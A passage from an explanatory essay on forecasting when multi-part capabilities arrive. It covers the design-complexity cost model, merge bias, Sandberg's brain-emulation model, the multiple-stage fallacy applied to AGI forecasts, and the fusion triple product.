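Outside customers can also help end a lag. The oil-channel drill that fixed the bicycle hub came from gun-making, where workshops used it to bore barrels. The forming tool that caused the imbalance also came from another trade, which shaped soft metals into items such as salt and pepper box caps. Bicycle makers paid for neither invention, though they had to adapt the forming tool to hardened metal.

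A forecaster can therefore ask, for each part of a capability, who else is paying for it. A part with large markets elsewhere may well be ready early, and may even be ready now. A part with no other use will probably advance only as fast as people invest in the capability itself, which makes it a good candidate for the last bottleneck. If no part has outside customers, the forecaster should expect the parts to advance at a similar pace. If all but one do, that one is more likely to lag behind the rest.

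When Edison was building his electric lighting system in 1880, good steam engines were ready because factories and ships had been paying for better ones for decades. Hardly anyone else needed a durable filament or a cheap way to distribute low-voltage current, and the lack of both held the system back. Operators of arc lights, the harsh lamps that lit streets and large halls, were already buying generators, but their lamps needed a different kind of supply, so Edison still had to develop his own generator.

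It therefore matters whether the outside customers want the same improvements to the part that the capability needs. Phone buyers will pay a high price for a small battery, whereas car buyers need thousands of times as much storage and care a great deal about its cost. A forecaster should look for spending on the property the capability lacks and ask whether it will continue, since phone buyers may prefer to pay for a better camera once the battery lasts comfortably through the day.

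## Why do interdependent parts improve more slowly?

Even when a better part is ready, using it can mean changing the parts around it. A car maker can fit a bigger battery to give a car more range, but the extra weight requires stronger suspension and brakes, which add more weight and use up some of the extra range. The change is worthwhile only if the gains exceed the losses, which becomes less likely as a change affects more parts. Interdependence can therefore slow a technology's progress even if money and talent go to the part that lags.

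T. P. Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production costs started a large literature on how costs fall with experience. In many industries, cost drops by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A typical figure is 20%, meaning the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. The percentage differs between technologies, and McNerney, Farmer and colleagues proposed in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) that it depends on how the parts of the design affect one another.

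### A model of trial and error

In their model, a technology has n parts, and its total cost is the sum of the parts' costs. A part can also be a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. In the simplest version, every change affects the same number of parts, d, including the part the engineers set out to change. So d is 1 if the parts are independent and 3 if each change also affects two other parts.

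Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. List the parts whose costs depend on it, including the part itself.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every part on the list.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before. Otherwise, keep the old ones.

Suppose a change to a pump also affects its motor and casing, and the pump costs $40, the motor $30 and the casing $30. A redesign that cuts the pump to $10 but raises the motor to $50 and the casing to $45 fails, because the total rises from $100 to $105. This is a milder form of the claim that one part cannot improve until the others do. The pump can improve even if the other two get worse, as long as the redesign adds no more to their combined cost than it saves on the pump.

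The model had two forerunners. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, showed that random search through a fixed set of possibilities for a one-part technology can produce the familiar cost curve, with irregular improvements that eventually stop. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (1998), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, described production as a recipe with many interacting steps and reproduced observed cost curves in computer simulations. McNerney and colleagues simplified the recipe model enough to derive its rate of improvement mathematically.

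### Why success becomes rare

Even a part that doesn't depend on any others gets harder to improve with each success. In a simple case, each attempt to improve the part draws a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the part now costs 0.1, one attempt in ten will lower its cost. At 0.01, only one in a hundred will.

If two parts have to change together, we can picture their new costs as a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The draws that lower the total cost fall in a triangle at the corner where both costs are low. If the parts now cost 0.1 each, their total is 0.2 and the triangle has an area of 0.2²/2, or 0.02, so one draw in 50 succeeds. With three parts at 0.1 each, the square becomes a cube and the triangle becomes a pyramid with a volume of 0.3³/6, or 0.0045, so about one draw in 222 succeeds.

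In general, for d parts with a combined cost of C (no greater than 1),

Chance of success = C^d / d!

where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. Mathematicians call the corner region a simplex and the whole box a hypercube, and the chance of success is the ratio of their volumes. Because C is raised to the power d, making every part ten times cheaper cuts the chance of a further success to a tenth if the parts are independent, but to a thousandth if three must change together.

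A success lowers the combined cost by the same fraction on average however cheap the parts already are (half for a single part, a quarter for three). A tenfold cost cut therefore always takes about the same number of successes, but the successes come further and further apart. After a slow start, this produces the model's main result:

Cost is proportional to (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

The parameter γ measures how hard it is to find a cheap version of a single part. It is 1 in the examples above and in the table. If γ were 2, only one draw in a hundred would fall below 0.1, instead of one in ten.

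| Parts that change together (d) | Chance of success at 0.1 per part | Chance of success at 0.01 per part | Total attempts for a further tenfold cost cut | Cost after total attempts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 100 times as many | 71% |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 222,000 | 1,000 times as many | 79% |
| 4 | 1 in 938 | 1 in 9.4 million | 10,000 times as many | 84% |

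Suppose engineers make the same number of attempts every year and have been working for one year. The cost will fall to a tenth of its present level in year 10 if the parts are independent, but not until year 1,000 if each change affects three parts. Real industries usually make more attempts as they grow, so their costs may keep falling at a useful pace.

The row for three parts comes close to the 80% that industries typically report. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that interdependence is the reason, because the rate depends only on the product of γ and d. Independent parts with a γ of 3 would produce the same curve, and γ is hard to measure separately.

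The number of parts, n, doesn't appear in the exponent. A design with 100 independent parts needs about ten times as many attempts as one with 10 parts to fall to the same fraction of its starting cost, because each part gets a tenth as many of them. From then on, both designs need ten times as many attempts for the next tenfold cut. Hiring ten times as many engineers would make up for the extra parts, but it would help much less with interdependence, because with three parts per change, ten times as many attempts lower the cost by a factor of only about 2.2.

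Having many parts therefore doesn't by itself make a technology improve slowly in the long run. A machine with thousands of nearly independent parts could improve faster than one with five parts where changing any one disrupts the others.

### One hard part and a staircase

In most real designs, changing some parts affects more of the design than changing others. Redesigning a laptop's case might mean changing the screen, keyboard and battery as well, for a total of four parts. But if a new battery requires changes only to the battery and the case, the case can also get cheaper whenever engineers redesign the battery. In the long run, how quickly the case gets cheaper therefore depends on the size of the smallest group of changes that includes it, which here is two.

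McNerney and colleagues calculate this number for every part. They call the largest value the design complexity, and it replaces d in the formula. So the part that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, sets the long-run rate of improvement for the whole technology.

They simulated several designs with seven parts. In one, improving the hardest part meant changing at least four parts together, while the next hardest required changing only two. The other parts became cheap, until the hardest one made up most of the total cost. The total cost then stayed flat for long periods and fell steeply on the rare occasions when that part improved. In another design, four parts were equally hard to improve. Its cost fell much more steadily, because an improvement in one of the four affected only that part's share of the cost.

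The total cost in this model is the sum of the parts' costs, so a dollar saved on any part lowers the total by a dollar. The hard part becomes a bottleneck even without a weakest-link rule, because there is eventually little left to save on the other parts. If the hard part costs $90 and the others cost $10 together, halving the cost of all the others lowers the total by only 5%. The number of finished products a fixed budget will buy follows the same harmonic mean as in Jones's model.

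The staircase partly supports the idea that progress can be fast once a single part is left to fix. After a large drop, the second-hardest part briefly matters again, and the cost falls faster until the hardest part dominates once more. This resembles the successive barriers in Ayres's history. But the drops come after long waits, and in the long run a design with one very hard part improves no faster than one whose parts are all that hard. A long pause also doesn't mean that a drop is due, because each attempt on the hard part has the same chance of success until one succeeds.

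Engineers in the model also choose parts at random, whereas the inventors in Rosenberg's account worked on the most restrictive constraint. In a seven-part design, concentrating on the bottleneck would give the right group of parts at most seven times as many attempts. If four parts have to change together, seven times as many attempts would lower the cost by only about 40%.

The model's engineers don't learn from their attempts either, so each redraw is independent of earlier ones. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better, and that the model's predictions could change if new designs depended on the current one. They also keep the network of dependencies fixed, though engineers often make progress by rearranging it.

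### The cost of complexity in evolution

A similar penalty appears in a much older model from evolutionary biology, which the British statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher introduced in 1930. His geometric model treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. The organism is fitter the closer it is to a single optimal point. A mutation moves it some distance from its current position in a random direction, and is beneficial if it ends up closer to the optimum.

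A small mutation has an even chance of moving an organism toward the optimum if only one trait matters. When many traits matter, most directions are nearly sideways, and a step directly sideways always ends farther from the optimum. For example, a mutation one-fifth as large as the distance to the optimum brings the organism closer about 45% of the time with three traits, but only 16% of the time with 100.

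In 2000 the geneticist H. Allen Orr calculated how quickly fitness rises in this model. He found that, for mutations of the same size, the rate falls at least in proportion to the number of traits, so doubling the traits at least halves the rate. This slowdown became known as the "cost of complexity".

This result differs from the finding that the number of parts doesn't affect a technology's long-run rate of improvement because Fisher's model assumes that every mutation affects every trait. Adding a trait therefore means that each mutation disturbs more traits, which in the cost model would raise d as well as n. If real mutations affect only a few traits, complexity may slow an organism's adaptation much less than Fisher's model predicts.

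Most genes do seem to affect only a few kinds of trait. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, counted how many groups of related traits each gene is associated with in four collections of human and mouse data. In two large human studies of common diseases and everyday variation, the median gene with any known association affected one or two groups. The median was 4 in a database of mouse genes and 11 in a database of inherited human disorders, and even 11 is far from all the groups. The counts depend heavily on how researchers group the traits, and a gene can have more effects than any one mutation in it.

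Mutations that affect many traits may sometimes speed up adaptation. Orr's calculation holds the total size of a mutation's effect constant, but Barbitoff and colleagues describe later work in which mutations that affect more traits also have larger effects, which can make adaptation faster. In their own data, genes that affect many traits were under stronger selection against harmful changes but also showed more signs of recent beneficial ones. Something similar may be true of technology. Alternating current required new generators, transformers and motors, but the gain was large enough to justify changing them all.

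The newest evidence is mixed. Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, estimated rates of adaptation from the genomes of mice, fruit flies and yeast. The rate was higher in yeast than in the two animals, as the cost of complexity predicts, but the three species differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence. Within each species, they grouped genes by how strongly selection resists changes to them, which it tends to do more strongly for genes with more connections to others. With 10 or 15 groups, adaptation was fastest in the middle of the range, but with four there was no consistent pattern. If connections indicate how many traits a gene affects, a moderate amount of interdependence may be better for adaptation than very little.

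How traits combine seems to matter less than one might expect. Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish (2026), in *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, replaced Fisher's rule with one where an organism is only as fit as its worst trait. They calculated how far below the optimum a population stays in the long run, when selection can no longer outpace harmful mutations. Additional traits increased this shortfall by a similar amount under both rules. The result concerns the level a population reaches, not how fast it gets there, but it is another case where complexity is a disadvantage with or without a weakest link.

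Complex organisms also adapt in smaller steps than simple ones when the optimum is fixed, but *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* (2014) found that they take larger steps when the environment keeps changing. Useful mutations are rarer in complex organisms, so the optimum can move further away before one appears, leaving the population a greater distance to cover.

### Tests on real technologies

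The most direct test of the cost model would be to calculate the design complexity of many products and compare it with how fast their costs had fallen. The complexity could be calculated from a design structure matrix, a grid in which engineers record which parts affect which others. McNerney and colleagues reproduce one for a car's brake system, with 13 components. The result would depend on the grid's level of detail, since one row for the whole fuel system gives a different complexity from a row for every valve.

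Hardly any suitable grids exist. Researchers have to interview many of the engineers who worked on a product to make one, which may be impossible for a product from thirty years ago. Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee of MIT looked for grids in fields whose rate of improvement they knew and found only one.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, extended the cost model to predict yearly rates of improvement, because nobody records the number of attempts. They assume that the stock of usable ideas grows by a steady percentage each year across all of science and technology, and that a field with more interdependent parts has more trouble using them. A field's yearly rate of improvement is then proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of parts each change affects. If each change affects two parts in one field and four in another, the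 first field should improve twice as fast. Fields also differ in how much they gain from changes in size. Doubling the size of a blast furnace, for instance, cuts costs by about 40%.

Basnet and Magee (2017) then tested this prediction in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. They studied 27 fields, including batteries, aircraft, wind power and MRI scanners, whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. For each field, they took about 100 of the most-cited patents and counted six words or word stems that inventors tend to use when describing one part or function interfering with another: "prevent", "undesir-", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantag-" and "overcom-". One capacitor patent, for example, describes the need to prevent the capacitor's liquid from leaking and damaging nearby components.

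Fields whose patents used these words less often did improve faster. The correlation between a field's yearly improvement and the inverse of its word count was 0.56, which would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand tries. Word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, and CT scanners, superconductors and MRI scanners were among the lowest. The correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of 14 fields, so it doesn't depend on one or two unusual cases.

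It is less clear that the words measure interdependence. In a sample of patents that Basnet and Magee read to check this, each of the six words referred to an interaction at least 72% of the time on average. But they counted any harmful side effect as an interaction, and inventors also write about failures and disadvantages when a technology is difficult for other reasons. Part of the correlation may therefore show only that difficult technologies improve slowly. Basnet and Magee also left out genome sequencing, because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the word counts meant little.

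Another patent measure predicts improvement better: how central a field's patents are in the network of citations between all American patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) describes research on 30 technologies that found this to be by far the most accurate of several patent measures. Interdependence could be one reason why some fields are more central than others, but a field's links to other fields may also matter in their own right, for example because they give it more solutions to borrow. Citations are better for forecasting how fast a technology will improve, while a list of which parts affect which others is more useful for working out why it improves slowly and what might speed it up.

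### Modular design and its price

If interdependence slows improvement, engineers can design products as modules that they can change separately as long as the connections between them stay the same. The cost model predicts a large benefit. Suppose a modular design costs twice as much as an integrated one at first, but a change to it affects one part instead of three. If both designs are already on their long-run curves, the modular one becomes cheaper once the number of attempts at improving each has roughly tripled. Once that number has grown tenfold, the modular design costs less than half as much as the integrated one.

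Physics limits how independent engineers can make a machine's parts. The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee summarise, compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can waste some of it by mismatching the electrical properties of neighbouring components, which keeps a change in one from disturbing the next. A machine built to deliver power has to match those properties to be efficient, which makes its components depend on one another. High power also produces side effects on a similar scale, such as heat, and designers may spend much of their time predicting and controlling them.

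Limits on weight and space cause the same difficulty. A designer can save weight by having one component do several jobs, as when an aircraft's wing also serves as a fuel tank, but anyone who changes the wing then has to consider the fuel as well. Using a separate component for each job would make the aircraft easier to improve but heavier. A product that already works may be able to lose some performance temporarily in exchange for faster progress later, but some of the capabilities that most need modular design may have no performance to spare. A modular version of an early aircraft, for example, might be too heavy to take off.

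Modules can also hinder improvements to the product as a whole. *Architectural knowledge generation* (2019) follows a leading maker of pharmaceutical processing equipment, which it calls Incuba. The equipment was modular, but the company decided to replace the overall design to keep its lead. Its engineers had to dissolve the existing boundaries between components and within the organisation, and work out how the components affected one another. They had not needed to know this before, because they could improve each of the old modules separately.

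## How do you date a capability that needs every part ready?

Knowing how quickly each part improves doesn't yet give a date for the whole. A capability that needs all its parts arrives when the last one does. If T₁ to Tₙ are the dates on which the n parts become good enough, the capability arrives at

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

The weakest-link rule applies to dates as well as levels. A capability that needs every part can't arrive before the last one is ready, so a single late part delays it even if the others are early. It therefore usually arrives later than the forecasts for its parts suggest.

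Suppose a capability needs three parts. Forecasters give each part an even chance of being ready by 2040, with a standard deviation of 10 years, so each has about two chances in three of arriving between 2030 and 2050. If the three dates are independent, the chance that all three parts are ready by 2040 is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and the expected date for the capability is about 2048. With five such parts, the expected date is about 2052.

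Real dates are seldom independent, because a recession or a generous funder can affect every part at once. If the dates are perfectly correlated, all the parts arrive at the same time and the chance stays at 50% however many parts there are. The table also covers a correlation of 0.5, where half the variance in each date comes from causes that all the parts share.

| Parts | Chance all are ready by 2040 (independent) | Chance all are ready by 2040 (correlation 0.5) | Expected date (independent) | Expected date (correlation 0.5) |
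|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2040 | 2040 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 2048 | 2046 |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 2052 | 2048 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 2055 | 2051 |

The delay also grows with uncertainty. If the standard deviation is 20 years instead of 10, the expected date for having all three independent parts ready moves from 2048 to 2057, even though the best guess for each part stays the same.

Needing every part adds the most delay when all the parts are expected at about the same time. If one of the three parts has a median of 2060 and the others stay at 2040, the expected date for the whole is about 2061, only a year later than for the slow part alone. A forecaster who is sure that one part is far behind can almost ignore the others.

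Checking later which parts are ready improves the forecast. Suppose the capability still doesn't exist in 2040. The expected date is 2048 if two of the three independent parts are ready by then, and 2053 if none are.

Project managers call the same effect merge bias, because it appears where parallel lines of work merge. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, gives the example of a building that has to pass a plumbing test and an electrical test. Each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is only 36%. Adding a heating test with the same odds lowers it to 22%.

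GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose 2011 schedule had 57 tasks leading into one delivery milestone, which was already five days late. The programme had not analysed how the risks combined. Even if each task independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance of all 57 doing so would be only 56%.

For decades, planners have estimated how long projects will take with the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which considers only the longest path through the schedule. As Ballesteros-Pérez notes in *M-PERT*, this method significantly underestimates the average duration because it ignores the other paths that merge with the longest one. MacCrimmon and Ryavec were already trying to determine the size and direction of its errors in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964).

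### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain and building a computer model that works the same way, neuron by neuron or in finer detail. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) sets four conditions for emulating a human brain: enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a way to scan a whole brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

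Nobody knows when any of these will be in place, so Sandberg drew possible dates at random. Each scenario has four steps:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, and work out the computing power this requires.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for how much computing a dollar will buy in future. The hardware is ready when the budget first buys enough.
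3. Draw a year within the next 30 when large-scale research begins. Scanning typically takes about 10 years from then, with a standard deviation of 10. Neuroscience starts from the same year but has a standard deviation of 30.
4. Take the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

The shared starting year makes the scanning and neuroscience dates move together to some extent, while the hardware date is independent of both.

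Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. The median arrival date was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053 and three-quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures exclude the 20% of scenarios in which computing stopped improving before it was good enough. He then repeated this with older data on computing, and with a curve that never levels off.

| Computing trend | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Never arrives | Part that comes last |
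|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

Changing the data moved the median by only five years, but it made neuroscience, rather than hardware, the part most likely to be ready last. Changing the curve to an exponential delayed the median by half a century. Although an exponential curve grows without limit, it gives a later date here because it follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster growth of recent years.

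A median that can move this much is not very useful as a prediction. Sandberg says so, and describes the results as largely a combination of his own guesses. The model is more useful for exploring how the order in which the parts arrive would change the consequences.

### Warning and overhang

If hardware is the last part to be ready, the world should get plenty of warning. Smaller brains need less computing power, so researchers would emulate small animals while they waited for computers powerful enough to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress, and few people might be watching. If scanning comes last, a handful of scanned brains might become the templates for many emulations.

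The last part to be ready also determines the size of the overhang. When hardware is last, the project has just enough money to run one emulation, so $1 million buys between a thousandth of an emulation and a whole one. When another part is last, computers may have been good enough for years and getting cheaper all that time. Suppose the computing for one emulation costs $1 billion when the hardware is first adequate, and the price halves every two years. If neuroscience takes another 20 years, the price will have fallen to about $1 million, and the original $1 billion will pay for about a thousand emulations.

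In the densest cluster of Sandberg's scenarios, $1 million bought fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in the top quarter it bought several billion or more. Those extreme cases combine a surprisingly simple brain with a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg was unsure how plausible they were. The longer a part has been finished when the last one arrives, the more abrupt the change, though the size of this effect is less certain than its direction.

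### Where the parts stand now

Computing, which has many other customers, has come closest to human scale. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse brain scan, and they gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has.

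Scanning has become much cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimated cost of $16,500 per neuron for reconstructing a worm's wiring in the 1980s, and about $100 per neuron for recent work on larval zebrafish. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams for adult fruit flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the one for the male nervous system. For the mouse, researchers have mapped about a cubic millimetre of the cortex, 0.2% of the brain.

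In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that just paying people to correct the errors in a map of the whole mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion. AI can now do most of that correction, and Schons thinks the entire map could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million.

Neuroscience seems to be furthest behind. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. A computer chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, yet nobody has produced a good emulation of the worm. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each responds or how quickly it recovers. Researchers need recordings from living worms to find that out, and the best so far capture a few minutes of activity in about half the neurons of a worm that can't move.

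The worm's case is therefore a single lag of about forty years. The last part was still hard even with every other part ready. It also attracted little effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Recording is harder still in mammals. Researchers can follow about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, and physical limits make it difficult to see deep into a living brain. A dead brain can stay under a microscope for as long as the scan takes, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect wiring maps to stay ahead of recordings. They recommend using small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry. Researchers would then apply those rules to larger brains, though nobody has yet shown that this will work.

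Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, but he allows for an extra 20 to 50 years in the human case. He doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up individual steps, because chemistry and physics determine how long it takes to prepare and image tissue.

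If events follow this order, the world may get a good deal of warning even with neuroscience as the bottleneck. Working emulations of flies and mice would come first. The last part would be a human scan, a project that would cost tens of billions of dollars and be hard to miss. The sudden breakthrough that worried Sandberg could happen only if someone already had a detailed human scan.

Warnings from small animals may be hard to interpret, though. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems described a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. According to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), it combines published models of about 140,000 fly neurons and of a fly's body. The neurons can't learn, and the team chose by hand how the neurons' signals would steer the body.

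Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a simulated worm's nervous system could also make a fly's body walk. They had trained a separate artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who suspect that even a randomly wired network might make the body walk. Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain. Better tests would check whether the model predicts the activity of real neurons, including when researchers switch some of them off.

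### Parts missing from the list

A forecast based on the latest date can be too early if its list of parts is incomplete, because adding a part can only delay the forecast or leave it unchanged. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts of brain emulation cover only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, and that the omitted technologies may include slow ones.

Sandberg's model leaves out at least two possible bottlenecks. One is computer memory, which he expected to be sufficient many years before processing power was. Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. The model also ignores the cost of energy, although in some of its scenarios a single emulation would use more electricity than the whole world was producing.

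According to Alstott, forecasters can find such bottlenecks even when their estimates are noisy. In the three-part example, if one part has a median of 2060 and the other two 2040, all with a standard deviation of 10 years, the slow part comes last about 87% of the time. So a forecaster may know which part needs more money and people well before knowing when the capability will arrive.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

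Anyone can make an event look nearly impossible by splitting it into enough steps. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was about 74%.

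The main error is to judge each stage without taking success in the earlier ones into account. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to pass the later ones. The same applies to the parts of a technology. The first part in the earlier table has a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. With a correlation of 0.5 between parts, the second has a two in three chance if the first is ready, and the third has a three in four chance if both are ready. The chance that ten parts are all ready is then 9%, whereas multiplying ten 50% chances together, as if the parts were independent, gives 0.1%.

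A forecaster may also treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. Silver's sixth stage was a possible fight at the party convention, but *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online reference entry, points out that Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Someone who never gives a stage more than an 80% chance will give any ten-stage plan at most an 11% chance.

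Yudkowsky goes too far in rejecting the whole method. He criticized, among others, the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could think of no likely alternative route. He also notes that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and that two examples can't show whether it usually fails. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but the difficulty is imagining success at the early steps vividly enough to estimate the later ones.

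### A forecast of under 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Transformative" here means roughly that AI can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at or below the cost of a human. AI must meet both the ability and the cost requirements to count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten conditions and give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold.

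| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
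| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The last five conditions lower it less than you might expect from their number, because removing all five would raise it only to about 1%.

A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion objects that the forecast requires success in every area separately, when a surplus in one could make up for a shortfall in another. For example, very efficient algorithms could compensate for expensive chips. The critic compares this to adding five random quantities. Their sum has an even chance of being above average, but a forecaster who required all five to be above average would put the chance at one in 32.

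Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that their probabilities are conditional. This addresses the objection that they treat the steps as independent, but a step can have a conditional probability without being necessary. Their cost condition does let better software make up for worse hardware, as the critic acknowledges.

A list of yes-or-no conditions also loses information about timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that if AGI algorithms arrive as late as 2038, little time will remain before 2043 to train them for nearly every job, whereas arrival in 2028 would leave 15 years. Some of the ten conditions must be met in sequence, so their durations add up, while others can progress in parallel. Estimating dates, as Sandberg did, would account for both.

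The deadline is still 17 years away, but there is already evidence about some of the steps. In 2023, one of the pair described GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as a help with programming. AI systems now complete long programming and research tasks with little supervision, so the 60% estimate for the algorithms looks low. The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen steeply, and AI already does many computer tasks for far less than $25 an hour.

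Learning in the physical world has gone more as they expected. They argued that self-driving cars learn slowly because simulations are imperfect and mistakes on real roads are expensive. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but only after years of real driving. Robots still can't do most manual jobs. None of the possible derailments has stopped AI so far, though three and a half years is little evidence about the next 17.

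Raising each of the first three probabilities to 90% and leaving the other seven alone increases the product from 0.4% to about 8%. AI that met those three conditions could also help design robots and chip factories, so the next two probabilities should probably be higher too. Raising those to 80% each brings the product to about 18%. These replacement figures are also guesses, and progress in robotics could justify lower or higher ones, but a forecast of under 1% is hard to defend.

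## Where has progress in some parts left the whole slow?

A forecast based on a list of parts assumes that the missing ones hold the capability back, however good the rest become. We can check this assumption against the long histories of fusion power and drug discovery. In both fields some parts improved enormously, yet fusion still supplies no electricity and new drugs became more expensive to find. Economists have looked for the same pattern across hundreds of industries, and they disagree about whether it exists.

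### Three conditions for fusion

Fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and merge only when they collide very fast, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. Physicists measure its temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons.

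A hot plasma also has to be dense enough for nuclei to collide often and has to keep its heat. The energy confinement time measures how well it keeps its heat, and equals the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes.

A simple energy balance shows why all three matter. Each reaction leaves about a fifth of its energy in the plasma, and this heats the remaining fuel. Because every reaction needs two nuclei, this heating grows with the square of the density n. The heat loss is 3nT/τ, where T is the temperature and τ the confinement time. The plasma keeps itself hot once the heating matches the loss, which happens when

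n × T × τ = 12T² / (⟨σv⟩ × E)

Here ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily two nuclei react at a given temperature, and E is the energy that each reaction leaves in the plasma. The left-hand side is the triple product. Between about 10 and 20 keV, ⟨σv⟩ rises roughly with the square of the temperature, so the right-hand side stays close to 3 × 10²¹ (in keV seconds per cubic metre). In this range, the triple product alone can therefore describe how close a machine is to a self-heating plasma.

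A fusion experiment can trade density against confinement time. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnetic fields, keeps a very thin plasma hot for a large part of a second or longer. A laser can instead crush a pellet of fuel to a huge density for less than a billionth of a second. But Wurzel and Hsu (2025) emphasise in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that neither density nor confinement time can make up for a low temperature. Below about 4 keV, a plasma radiates away more energy than its own reactions put back, however dense it is or however long it is confined. One experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had a triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) above 10²¹, which would have been about enough to break even at 20 keV, but its temperature was only 2.6 keV.

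In the terms used earlier, density and confinement time multiply, like the tasks in Kremer's model, while temperature is more like a pass mark.

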